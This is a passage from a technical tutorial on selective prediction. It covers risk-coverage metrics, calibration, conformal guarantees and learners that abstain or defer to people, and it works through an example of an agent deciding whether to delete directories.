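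The choice of summary can change which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors below its correct predictions, yet it had the worse AURC. A few confident errors out of 446 caused this. The images involved were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test data.

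Still, a heavy penalty for confident errors can be appropriate when an error loses much more than a success gains. Suppose two systems each handle 20 cases. System X makes one error, on its most confident prediction, and system Y makes ten errors, on its ten least confident predictions. Y has the better AURC (0.166 against 0.180), while X has the better AUGRC (0.05 against 0.14). If a success gains 1 and an error loses 1, X is more useful, as AUGRC indicates, because it can act on every case and gain 18, while Y can gain at most 10. With the directory payoffs, Y is more useful, as AURC indicates, because it can still gain 10 by acting on its ten most confident cases, while X can never gain more than 0, since its one error cancels out 19 successes.

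Another summary is the AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would give. This difference is meant to measure only the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues cite work showing that it still depends on accuracy. Another common score, the failure AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it ignores how many predictions are wrong.

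Some systems don't have a curve. A language model trained to say "I don't know", for example, may have only one level of coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the competing method's threshold until both have the same coverage, then compares their error rates. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets a series of target error rates, tunes the threshold to each, and measures how far the error rate on test data is from the target. This difference is closer to what an operator needs to know, but a threshold tuned on a limited sample can miss its target by chance, so researchers have looked for guaranteed bounds on selective risk.

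### What calibration adds

A risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Squaring every probability would leave the curve unchanged, but 0.97 would become 0.94, and the agent would stop deleting directories that it should delete. The agent can compare a score with a threshold derived from payoffs only if the score is calibrated, at least near the threshold.

Many useful confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into conditions and had a separate model judge how strongly each sentence of evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The confidence in the final answer is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any condition marked as critical. They found that withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced errors when the system still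 answered a moderate share of cases. But a confidence of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right, so the score can be used to choose which answers to withhold first, but not how many to withhold for a given set of payoffs.

If the probabilities are calibrated, 97% of the directories given a probability of 0.97 are unused, so deleting them yields an average of 0.40, as the agent expects. The threshold rule then does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only this probability.

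But a calibrated probability may contain very little information. An agent that always predicts the base rate is calibrated, but it can't separate safe cases from unsafe ones. Suppose 970 of 1,000 directories are unused, and the agent gives each a 0.97 probability of being unused without looking inside any of them. It deletes all 1,000 and scores 400, whereas an agent that could tell the two kinds apart would delete only the 970 unused ones and score 970. If only 900 were unused, the first agent would give every directory 0.90 and delete nothing.

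Overall calibration can also hide a group on which acting has a negative payoff. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.97 to every log folder and database folder is calibrated overall, and its total payoff of 400 matches its forecast. That total combines a gain of 720 on the log folders with a loss of 320 on the database folders.

Calibration may also fail to carry over to new data. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested a 14-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-14B, on factual questions. For a given threshold τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ, and an abstention 0, so the model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds τ. At a fixed threshold, the average score per question is

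$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau),$$

so answering beats constant abstention only if the share of released answers that are correct is above τ.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to predict whether the model's answers were correct. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's own judgment of its answers, and calibrated both on the same 500 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised average coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a different set of questions for which it had not been recalibrated, the selector again did better than the filter, but its average score was lower than if it had never answered. Its answers must therefore have been correct less often than required at one or both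 thresholds. Directory D poses the same problem, because the record of the model that gives it a probability of 0.97 comes from other kinds of directories.

### Calibration where decisions depend on it

Two stronger requirements address the calibration errors that affect decisions. Zhao and colleagues proposed one of them, *decision calibration*, in 2021. It covers a chosen set of decision-makers, each with its own payoffs, who take the action that looks best given the predictions. For each decision-maker, the loss implied by the predictions must equal the average actual loss.

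In the directory example, this means that the agent's average probability for the directories it deletes must equal the share of them that are unused, and the same must hold for the directories it leaves alone. The estimator that gave 0.97 or 0.91 at random fails this test. Its estimates are right on average over all 1,000 directories, but it gave 0.97 to each of the 500 that the agent deletes, and only 94% of those are unused.

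For a yes-or-no question, decision calibration at every threshold amounts to ordinary calibration. If the estimates are right on average for all cases above 0.95 and for all cases above 0.96, they must also be right on average for the cases in between. Decision calibration differs more from ordinary calibration when there are many possible outcomes but only a few actions. Ordinary calibration must then hold for every distribution the system might output, while decision calibration only has to hold for each group of cases that lead to the same action.

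The agent that gives every directory 0.97 deletes all of them, and 97% are unused, so it passes decision calibration even though its estimate is too high for database folders. *Multicalibration* requires the predictions to be calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If someone has put database folders on the list, the estimate of 0.97 fails, because only 79% of them are unused. Correcting the estimates to 0.99 for log folders and 0.79 for database folders raises the payoff from 400 to 720.

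The list can contain many groups, such as all directories owned by one team or above a certain size, but each group needs enough data to check. In a group of 30 directories, one case changes the observed frequency by more than three percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 0.97 and the threshold. Multicalibration also doesn't help with directory D if no group on the list contains past cases like it.

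### Which scores reflect the value of a decision

Researchers often want to compare two systems before anyone knows the exact payoffs. One popular score for this is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sort predictions into bins by probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

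An agent with a lower calibration error can make worse decisions. The agent that gives 0.97 to every folder has an error of zero and earns 400. Another agent might give 0.96 to the log folders and 0.80 to the database folders. Its estimates are off by 0.03 and 0.01, so its calibration error is 0.028, but it earns 720 because it deletes only the log folders.

In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) developed a general test for this kind of mismatch. They call a score *decision-aligned* with a family of decisions if the decisions can be weighted so that the score always ranks systems by their weighted average payoff. The family might contain every yes-or-no decision like the directory one, with thresholds anywhere between 0 and 1.

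They proved that expected calibration error is not decision-aligned with that family, whatever the weighting. The total payoff is a sum over cases, so the effect of changing the prediction for one directory doesn't depend on the predictions for the others. The effect on calibration error can depend on them, because an overestimate may cancel out an underestimate in the same bin. The area under the retention curve, a metric related to AURC that tracks performance as the system discards its least certain cases, fails for the same reason. So does a score for how well the uncertainty detects errors.

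For yes-or-no decisions, three familiar scores do pass the test, but each builds in an assumption about which thresholds matter. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5, where both types of error are equally bad. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, weights every threshold equally. The log loss, which penalizes a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.95 gets about five times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings "pathological". That seems harsh for the Brier score, because equal weights are a natural choice for someone with no idea of the payoffs, though a poor one for someone who knows that mistakes will be serious.

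Schneider and colleagues' result about abstention covers a different setting, in which the system predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind power, by giving a mean and a variance. Its penalty is the squared error if it issues the prediction and a fixed λ if it abstains, so it should issue the prediction when its variance is no greater than λ. They proved that none of the six scores they examined, which include expected calibration error, mean squared error and log loss, is decision-aligned with the family of all positive values of λ. The proof does not cover abstention in classification. The directory example is a classification case, and their result for yes-or-no decisions covers it.

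Log loss fails to be decision-aligned only because the weighting it would need puts so much weight on tiny abstention costs that the average loss becomes infinite. If every abstention cost and every predicted variance is above some positive number ε, log loss is decision-aligned, with a weight of ε/λ² on each cost λ. Half of the weight then falls on costs between ε and 2ε, so log loss mainly rewards systems that do well when the abstention cost is very low.

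Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible weighting and scoring systems by their weighted average payoff. In their main experiments, these scores matched the ranking by payoff better than the usual scores did, but the researchers had built them from the same types of payoff. A harder test used the decisions of a wind farm operator who must bid to supply electricity a day ahead. The median rank correlation with actual payoffs was −0.24 for expected calibration error, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for each of the two proposed scores. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero for both proposed scores, so this is weak evidence that they would pick the better system in practice. Someone who knows the payoffs, as in the directory example, can skip the weighting and measure the average payoff at the threshold of 0.95.

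### When a person can decide instead

So far the agent has chosen only between deleting a directory and leaving it alone. If it can hand the case to a person, the threshold also depends on how good that person's decisions are. Systems that estimate this from data and choose which cases to hand over are said to *learn to defer*.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, c(x), varies with the input x. The classifier rejects when the probability of its best label is at most 1 − c(x). Suppose every error has a cost of 1 and a person takes over each rejected case. Then c(x) is the person's chance of being wrong about x, plus the cost of their time. If their time has no cost, the system should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. An agent that is 97% sure should then leave the decision about the directory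 to an owner who is right 99% of the time, but not to a colleague who is right 90% of the time.

With the directory payoffs, what matters most is how often the person would prevent a wrong deletion. Suppose asking costs k, the owner always recognizes an unused directory, and she notices that a directory is in use with probability q. If the agent asks and follows her answer, it avoids a share q of the wrong deletions. Deleting without asking is then better than asking only if

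$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{19q}.$$

Asking is better than leaving the directory alone if

$$p > \frac{k + 19(1-q)}{1 + 19(1-q)}.$$

At a cost of 0.2 per question, the agent should do the following:

| Share of wrong deletions the owner prevents | Leave alone if p is below | Ask if p is between | Delete without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 80% | 0.833 | 0.833 and 0.987 | 0.987 |
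| 50% | 0.924 | 0.924 and 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 20% | 0.95 | never | 0.95 |

Asking an attentive owner is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, even for directories that are probably in use. But if the owner approves most requests without looking, asking is pointless and the threshold returns to 0.95. At p = 0.97, the agent should ask any owner who prevents at least half of the wrong deletions. The option to ask changes the recommended action, but it changes it for all four directories, because a single probability still gives the agent no reason to treat them differently.

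The agent also has to estimate the owner's reliability, q. Like p, q varies from case to case, because she may know her own project well but remember little about a folder she inherited. The agent can estimate q from her past decisions, but only where somebody later found out whether she was right. If she starts to trust the agent and checks its requests less carefully, q falls, and an agent that relies on her old record will ask when it should leave the directory alone.

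## Error guarantees from held-out data

A threshold of 0.95 works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate near 0.95. Another approach uses the agent's confidence only to rank cases, and sets the threshold using *held-out data*, which are cases with known correct answers that the system did not train on. The goal is a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the deletions will be mistakes". With the directory payoffs, deleting stops being worthwhile at a 5% error rate.

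Suppose that e of n comparable directories were in use. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

The left side is the probability of finding e or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is b. For directory A, with 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the bound is about 4%. For directory B, with one mistake in 30, it is about 15%. At a 5% limit the agent may delete A but not B, even though the observed error rates are close, at 3% and 3.3%. If the true rate for directories like B were 5%, a sample of 30 would contain at most one mistake 55% of the time, so B's record is weak evidence that the rate is below 5%.

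If there were no mistakes, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. A 5% limit requires 59 cases with no mistakes, or 93 cases with one. A limit of 0.1%, which suits a deletion that could lose 999 times what it gains, requires 2,995 cases with no mistakes.

If the true error rate for B is near 3%, an agent that leaves such directories alone gives up about 0.4 per directory. A rule based on the upper bound can incur this loss, but it protects against relying on a sample that happens to contain unusually few errors.

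### Selection with guaranteed risk

An operator usually wants the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because it gives the highest coverage. But if the operator tries many thresholds on the same data, one of them may pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm that allows for this. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, m held-out cases, a target risk r\*, and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. It works as follows:

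1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, so that the system accepts the more confident half.
3. Count the errors among the accepted cases and compute the upper bound on their error rate, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of 0.05.
4. If the bound is below r\*, move the threshold down, halfway to the lowest position still in the search. If not, move it up, halfway to the highest.
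5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the algorithm has tested ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 cases, the algorithm tests ten thresholds. If δ is 5%, each bound may fail with probability 0.5%, so the chance that any of the ten fails is at most 5%. Suppose the target error rate is also 5%, and the 500 most confident cases contain 4 errors. The bound is about 2.5%, so the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept 750 cases. If those contain 30 errors, the bound is about 6.2%, which exceeds the target, so the algorithm tries 625 next. Testing ten thresholds makes each bound looser. For directory A, 30 mistakes in 1,000 now give a bound of about 4.7% instead of 4%, which still meets the target.

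Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. Their CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it classified all of them. With a target of 1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a network with a 2% target answered on 21% of the images. On the much larger ImageNet, one network answered on 59% with a 2% target, but a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

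Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that the binary search may not find a threshold that meets the target. Raising the threshold can increase selective risk, because it may remove correct answers and leave a confident error in place. They are right about the search, but the bound still holds for every threshold the algorithm tests. An operator can therefore refuse to use the system if the returned bound is higher than the target.

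### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses held-out data to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It starts with a score for each held-out case that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With N held-out cases and an allowed error rate ε, the method sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest. Call this score $\hat q$. For a new input x, the *prediction set* contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-\hat q$:

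$$C(x)=\{\,y:\hat p(y\mid x)\ge 1-\hat q\,\},\qquad \Pr[Y\in C(X)]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

(Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of cases on which a system acts.)

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the held-out cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it is no higher than $\hat q$ with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the sets are then larger.

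Suppose the agent gave every comparable directory a 0.97 probability of being unused. Each unused directory has a score of 0.03, and each one in use has a score of 0.97. For A, with ε = 0.05, the method takes the 951st smallest of 1,000 scores, which is 0.03. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.97 to be included, so the set contains only "unused". For B, the method takes the largest of the 30 scores, which is 0.97. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.03, so the set contains both "unused" and "in use".

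### One member in the set as permission to act

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that uses conformal prediction to determine when to act and when to ask a person. Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction determines which ones stay in the set. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot if none is right.

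Ren and colleagues calibrated the planner on 400 scenarios, using a stricter version of the method whose guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration data collected. Guaranteeing 85% success in this sense requires calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

In a kitchen test with an 85% success target, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds options until the language model's probabilities for them reach a preset total, had the same success rate but asked for help in 81% of trials. Without help, the robot chose a correct plan in 62% of trials. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, which was biased toward the last two options, the robot still chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%.

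The robot completed 76% of the kitchen tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that the person gives the right answer. Ren and colleagues also extended the method to multi-step plans.

The guarantee also does not establish that the robot can safely act alone, because the 15% error allowance applies to all cases, including those where the robot asks for help. In the kitchen test, the robot acted without help on 33% of the tasks. If all the errors fell in that third, 45% of its unassisted choices could be wrong while the guarantee still held. An operator who cares about unassisted actions needs either a bound on selective risk or a separate measurement of the error rate among one-member sets.

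### Conformal risk control and abstention

*Conformal risk control* extends the method from sets that miss the right answer to other losses, as long as a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used it to decide when a language model should answer a question. The loss is 1 if the model answers wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With n held-out questions, the method picks the lowest threshold λ for which

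$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $L_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the held-out questions and α is the limit. For this loss, the left side is just (errors + 1)/(n + 1), so the rule counts the new question as if the model had already got it wrong. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on a new question is then at most α. The rule is rarely much too cautious. Under some further conditions the expected loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the limit, and *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) constructs cases in which the gap comes as close to that as one likes.

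Applied to the directories, this rule gives the same answers as the upper bound, but with less data.

| | Directory A | Directory B | Error-free cases needed for a 5% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 3.0% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Conformal risk control | 3.1% | 6.5% | 19 | 999 |
| 95% upper bound | about 4% | about 15% | 59 | 2,995 |

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds only on average over the held-out samples the agent might have collected, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold whose true error rate is well above the limit. The upper bound controls how often that happens.

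Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues computed the confidence score by taking the model's default answer, generating ten more at random, and having the same model judge how many agreed with the default. They tested the method with Gemini Pro on two sets of questions. On Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long, they set an error limit of 10% and calibrated on 3,200 questions. The model abstained on 11% of the test questions and answered another 6.5% wrongly. When they used the probability of the answer's text as the score instead, the model abstained on 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

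These error rates are measured over all questions, including those the model did not answer. The text-probability version met its 10% limit, but about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. The difference grows as the system answers fewer questions. If it answers only a fifth, a 5% limit on this loss allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this loss because the method requires one that never increases as the threshold rises. They also tested variants that bound the loss with high probability. One of these, calibrated on 300 questions, had an average loss of 11.4%, which its guarantee should make rare.

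The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. In a sample of 100 answers to the Temporal Sequences questions, a standard word-overlap measure misgraded 45, while a grader built from the language model misgraded 4. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement between samples can also be misleading, because a model can repeat a widely memorized misconception consistently and confidently. Calibration counts such errors if they occur in the held-out data, but raising the threshold does not remove them.

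A system can also withhold part of an answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* describes Mohri and Hashimoto's *conformal factuality* as moving from specific claims to vaguer ones and returning the most specific claim that meets the guarantee. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give guarantees for both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. They adjust the model's confidence using its internal representations, which they treat as a sign of how much knowledge went into the answer. In their experiments, 75% of the answers given were correct. That may be accurate enough for a trivia assistant, but a deletion with the payoffs in the directory example requires more than 95%.

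### Prediction sets for risk-averse decisions

So far the payoffs have affected only the choice of error limit. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, use them to construct the sets as well. They argue that calibrated probabilities suit an agent that maximizes its expected payoff, while prediction sets suit an agent that wants a payoff it can count on with high probability. For each input x, such an agent picks an action a(x) and a floor ν(x), and it tries to make the average floor as high as possible subject to

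$$\Pr[u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X)]\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where u is the payoff. Finance calls the highest such floor for an action its *value at risk*.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only the prediction set, its best policy is *max-min*, which takes the action whose worst payoff over the set is highest. They also prove that with well-designed sets, max-min achieves the same average guaranteed payoff as the best policy that knows all the probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives a version of the argument. If an action's payoff is at least ν with probability 1 − α, then the outcomes for which its payoff is at least ν form a set that contains the true outcome with probability 1 − α. Max-min applied to that set chooses an action whose payoff is at least ν for every outcome in it.

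If the set for a directory contains only "unused", an agent following max-min deletes the directory. If the set also contains "in use", the agent leaves the directory alone, because deletion could have a payoff of −19. It does not ask the owner, even if she always answers correctly and asking reduces the payoff by only 0.2, because the worst payoff is −0.2 from asking and 0 from leaving the directory alone. Yet if the probability that the directory is unused is 0.97, asking has an expected payoff of 0.77. KnowNo's rule of asking whenever the set has several members therefore needs a justification other than max-min.

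Value at risk also does not account for how bad the unlikely outcomes are. Suppose a wrong deletion has a payoff of −99 instead of −19. The expected payoff of deleting at a probability of 0.97 is now −2. But the chance of the loss is only 3%, so with α = 0.05 the guaranteed floor is still +1 and the agent would delete. Someone has to lower α when the stakes rise, because the rule does not adjust it.

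The best sets in this theory use the overall error allowance where it raises the floor most, so some inputs get less protection than others. In the earlier example of log and database folders, the overall error rate is low enough that with α = 0.05 the agent can claim a floor of +1 for every folder, even though deleting the database folders loses on average. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees for each group on a list. A separate 5% error limit for database folders would stop the agent from deleting them all.

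*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold for each action separately. The system can therefore no longer offset errors among its deletions with safe decisions to do nothing, as it could under KnowNo. For deletions, the requirement is a limit on selective risk. However, prediction sets can then no longer fully replace the full probabilities. The best sets still give a valid policy of equal value, but some policies that satisfy the requirement may do better than any policy built from sets.

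These methods require the outcome of each possible action, but records often show only the outcome of the action taken. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates on past cases where the recorded action matches what the new policy would do, and weights each case by the inverse of the probability that the old policy chose that action. If the old policy deleted one in ten directories of some type, each such deletion counts ten times. If it never deleted database folders, the log has no cases for calibrating a new policy that would delete them.

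### Why no method covers each case

Conformal guarantees are averages over cases, and an operator might prefer a guarantee that holds for the directory at hand. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that when inputs vary continuously, any method that achieves such a guarantee for every distribution must produce prediction sets that rule out almost nothing.

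With continuous inputs, a new case almost never matches a past case exactly. The labels near the new case could follow a different pattern from those elsewhere, and the data would look the same. A method that must be right whatever that pattern is cannot safely exclude any label.

Guarantees for individual groups are still possible if each has enough cases. The 9 mistakes among the 900 log folders give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate. For the 100 database folders, with 21 mistakes, the bound is about 29%. Both bounds are more useful than the 4% bound for all 1,000 folders together. Dividing the groups further soon leaves too few cases in each, because even a group without mistakes needs at least 59 cases for its bound to fall below 5%.

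Directory D is a harder problem because it is unlike any the model has encountered, so exchangeability fails. The calculation doesn't reveal this, because the held-out cases still give the same threshold and the prediction set for D still contains only "unused". *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* claims no conformal guarantee for its tuned thresholds, including when the distribution changes. Terven and colleagues' selector had this problem when it was moved from TriviaQA to a different set of questions.

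### Abstaining when the distribution has changed

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that abstention makes some guarantees possible even when the new cases come from an arbitrary distribution. One of their examples is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by Covid-19. In their *PQ learning* model, the learner gets labeled examples from a distribution P and unlabeled examples from the new distribution Q. It must make few errors on cases from Q and abstain on few cases from P. The true labeling rule must be the same in both distributions and belong to a known class of rules.

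The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the labeled examples. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new examples. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on all the training examples, so when the search stops, the remaining inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the new examples.

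The unlabeled examples are essential. A selective classifier that fixes in advance which inputs to accept will accept some that it misclassifies, and an adversary who finds one can submit it repeatedly. Rejectron can reject the resulting cluster because it receives the unlabeled examples before deciding which to reject.

With n examples of each kind, Rejectron's error rate on Q is at most 2ε\* and its rejection rate on P is at most ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

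$$\varepsilon^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% takes about 2 million labeled and 2 million unlabeled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes no learner can avoid the square root, so halving the guaranteed rate takes about four times as much data. This error rate is also a fraction of all cases from Q, including rejected ones, so it can be much lower than the selective risk.

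The theorem sets no fixed limit on how many cases from Q the learner rejects. If Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may have to reject all of them, which would make it safe but useless. The theorem also does not apply if the labeling rule changes, for example if a company decides that old project files must now be kept for ten years.

Later work has made the approach more practical and more general. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors, which can be hard to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives complete algorithms for several basic classes, including *halfspaces*, which separate two labels with a flat boundary, and keeps the computation manageable as the number of features grows. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) allows for data that no rule in the class fits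 perfectly. Its error bound includes the training error multiplied by a factor R greater than 1, so a small error on familiar cases can become a larger one on new cases. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a PQ learner by dividing the inputs into regions and rejecting every input in an unreliable region. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to systems that imitate an expert in an environment whose behavior has changed.

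An agent that used Rejectron could respond sensibly to a batch of directories like D. Suppose some rule fits every directory in the agent's training data but labels many of the new ones "in use". The agent rejects the directories on which that rule and its own classifier disagree, and either leaves them alone or asks. But the guarantee limits only the share of errors in a batch. If D is the one unfamiliar directory among thousands of ordinary ones, a disagreement about D alone is too small to trigger a rejection, and the agent may still delete it.

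## Learners that act only where everything consistent with the evidence agrees

Rejectron rejects inputs on which two rules that fit the training data disagree, but it needs a large batch of new inputs to find the disagreement. A stricter agent can apply the same idea to each decision separately. It tracks every possibility that its evidence leaves open and acts only if the action is right in all of them. It represents its uncertainty as this set of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities.

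*Epistemic logic*, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, defines knowledge in the same way. It writes $K\varphi$ for "the agent knows that φ" and uses the rule

$$K\varphi \text{ is true in } s \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from } s.$$

There are four possibilities for the directory in the earlier example: nobody has opened it for years, only the nightly backup opens it, it belongs to a closed project, or somebody is using it. The agent knows that the directory is unused once it has ruled out the last possibility, even if it hasn't found out which of the other three is true. Until then it does not know, whether the chance that somebody is using the directory is 3% or one in a million.

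This kind of knowledge avoids the lottery problem. If the agent knows of each of 100 directories that it is unused, it also knows that all 100 are unused, because each claim holds in every open possibility. Whatever the agent knows is also true, because in this logic the actual situation is always one of the open possibilities. An engineer can't guarantee that for a real agent, and an agent that mistakenly rules out the actual situation can be certain of something false.

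*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses an operator of this form to explain a classifier's decisions. In its example, a classifier accepts a loan application only if the applicant has a job and is also either male or a property owner. It rejects Alice, a woman who has a job but rents her home. Whether an agent can be sure of this rejection depends on which of her features it can observe. Knowing only that she is a woman who rents is enough, because the classifier rejects every applicant with those two features, but knowing only that she is a woman with a job is not, because the classifier accepts such women if they own property.

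### A threshold on a line

A learner can apply the same test to hypotheses. Suppose a directory is unused exactly when nobody has opened it for more than some number of days, and the agent doesn't know the number. In its six labeled examples, the directories last opened 12, 40 and 90 days ago are in use, and those last opened 200, 400 and 700 days ago are unused. Any cutoff between 90 and 200 days fits these examples. The set of hypotheses that fit all the labeled examples is called the *version space*.

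Every cutoff in the version space labels a directory last opened 500 days ago "unused", so the agent may delete it. They all label a directory last opened 60 days ago "in use". At 150 days they disagree, and the agent answers "I don't know". It can then leave the directory alone or ask the owner, and her answer narrows the range where the cutoffs disagree.

The agent is certain about the 500-day directory after very few examples, whereas it took 59 error-free cases to bring the 95% upper bound on an error rate below 5%. The difference arises because the agent assumes that some cutoff is exactly right.

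The gap shrinks quickly as random examples come in. After m examples, a new directory falls in the gap only if it is closer to the true cutoff than every example on its side. At most two of the m + 1 directories can be the closest on their side, so the probability is at most 2/(m + 1). After 999 examples, the agent says "I don't know" for at most 0.2% of new directories on average, and it never gives a wrong answer.

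### Learners that never answer wrongly

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied how to teach a machine a complicated concept. A teacher breaks the concept into simpler ones, each corresponding to a gate in a logic circuit, and teaches one per lesson from random labeled examples. A *reliable* learner never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "I don't know". A *useful* learner rarely says "I don't know". Usefulness is required because a learner that never answers is still reliable.

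Reliability helps because later lessons build on earlier ones. If a machine judged each of 50 subconcepts correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 50 right for only about 60% of inputs. With reliable learners, a gap in an early lesson can lead to "I don't know" later, but never to a wrong answer.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a framework for such learners, called KWIK after the title's initials. The environment picks a true rule from a class H that the learner knows, then presents inputs in any order. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". The run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner sees the correct output only after it answers "I don't know", and the number of times it can give that answer must be limited.

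For a finite class without noise, a simple algorithm meets these conditions:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits the outputs seen so far.
2. Collect the predictions of all these hypotheses for the new input.
3. If they agree, give that prediction.
4. If they disagree, answer "I don't know", observe the correct output, and discard every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner gives this answer at most |H| − 1 times.

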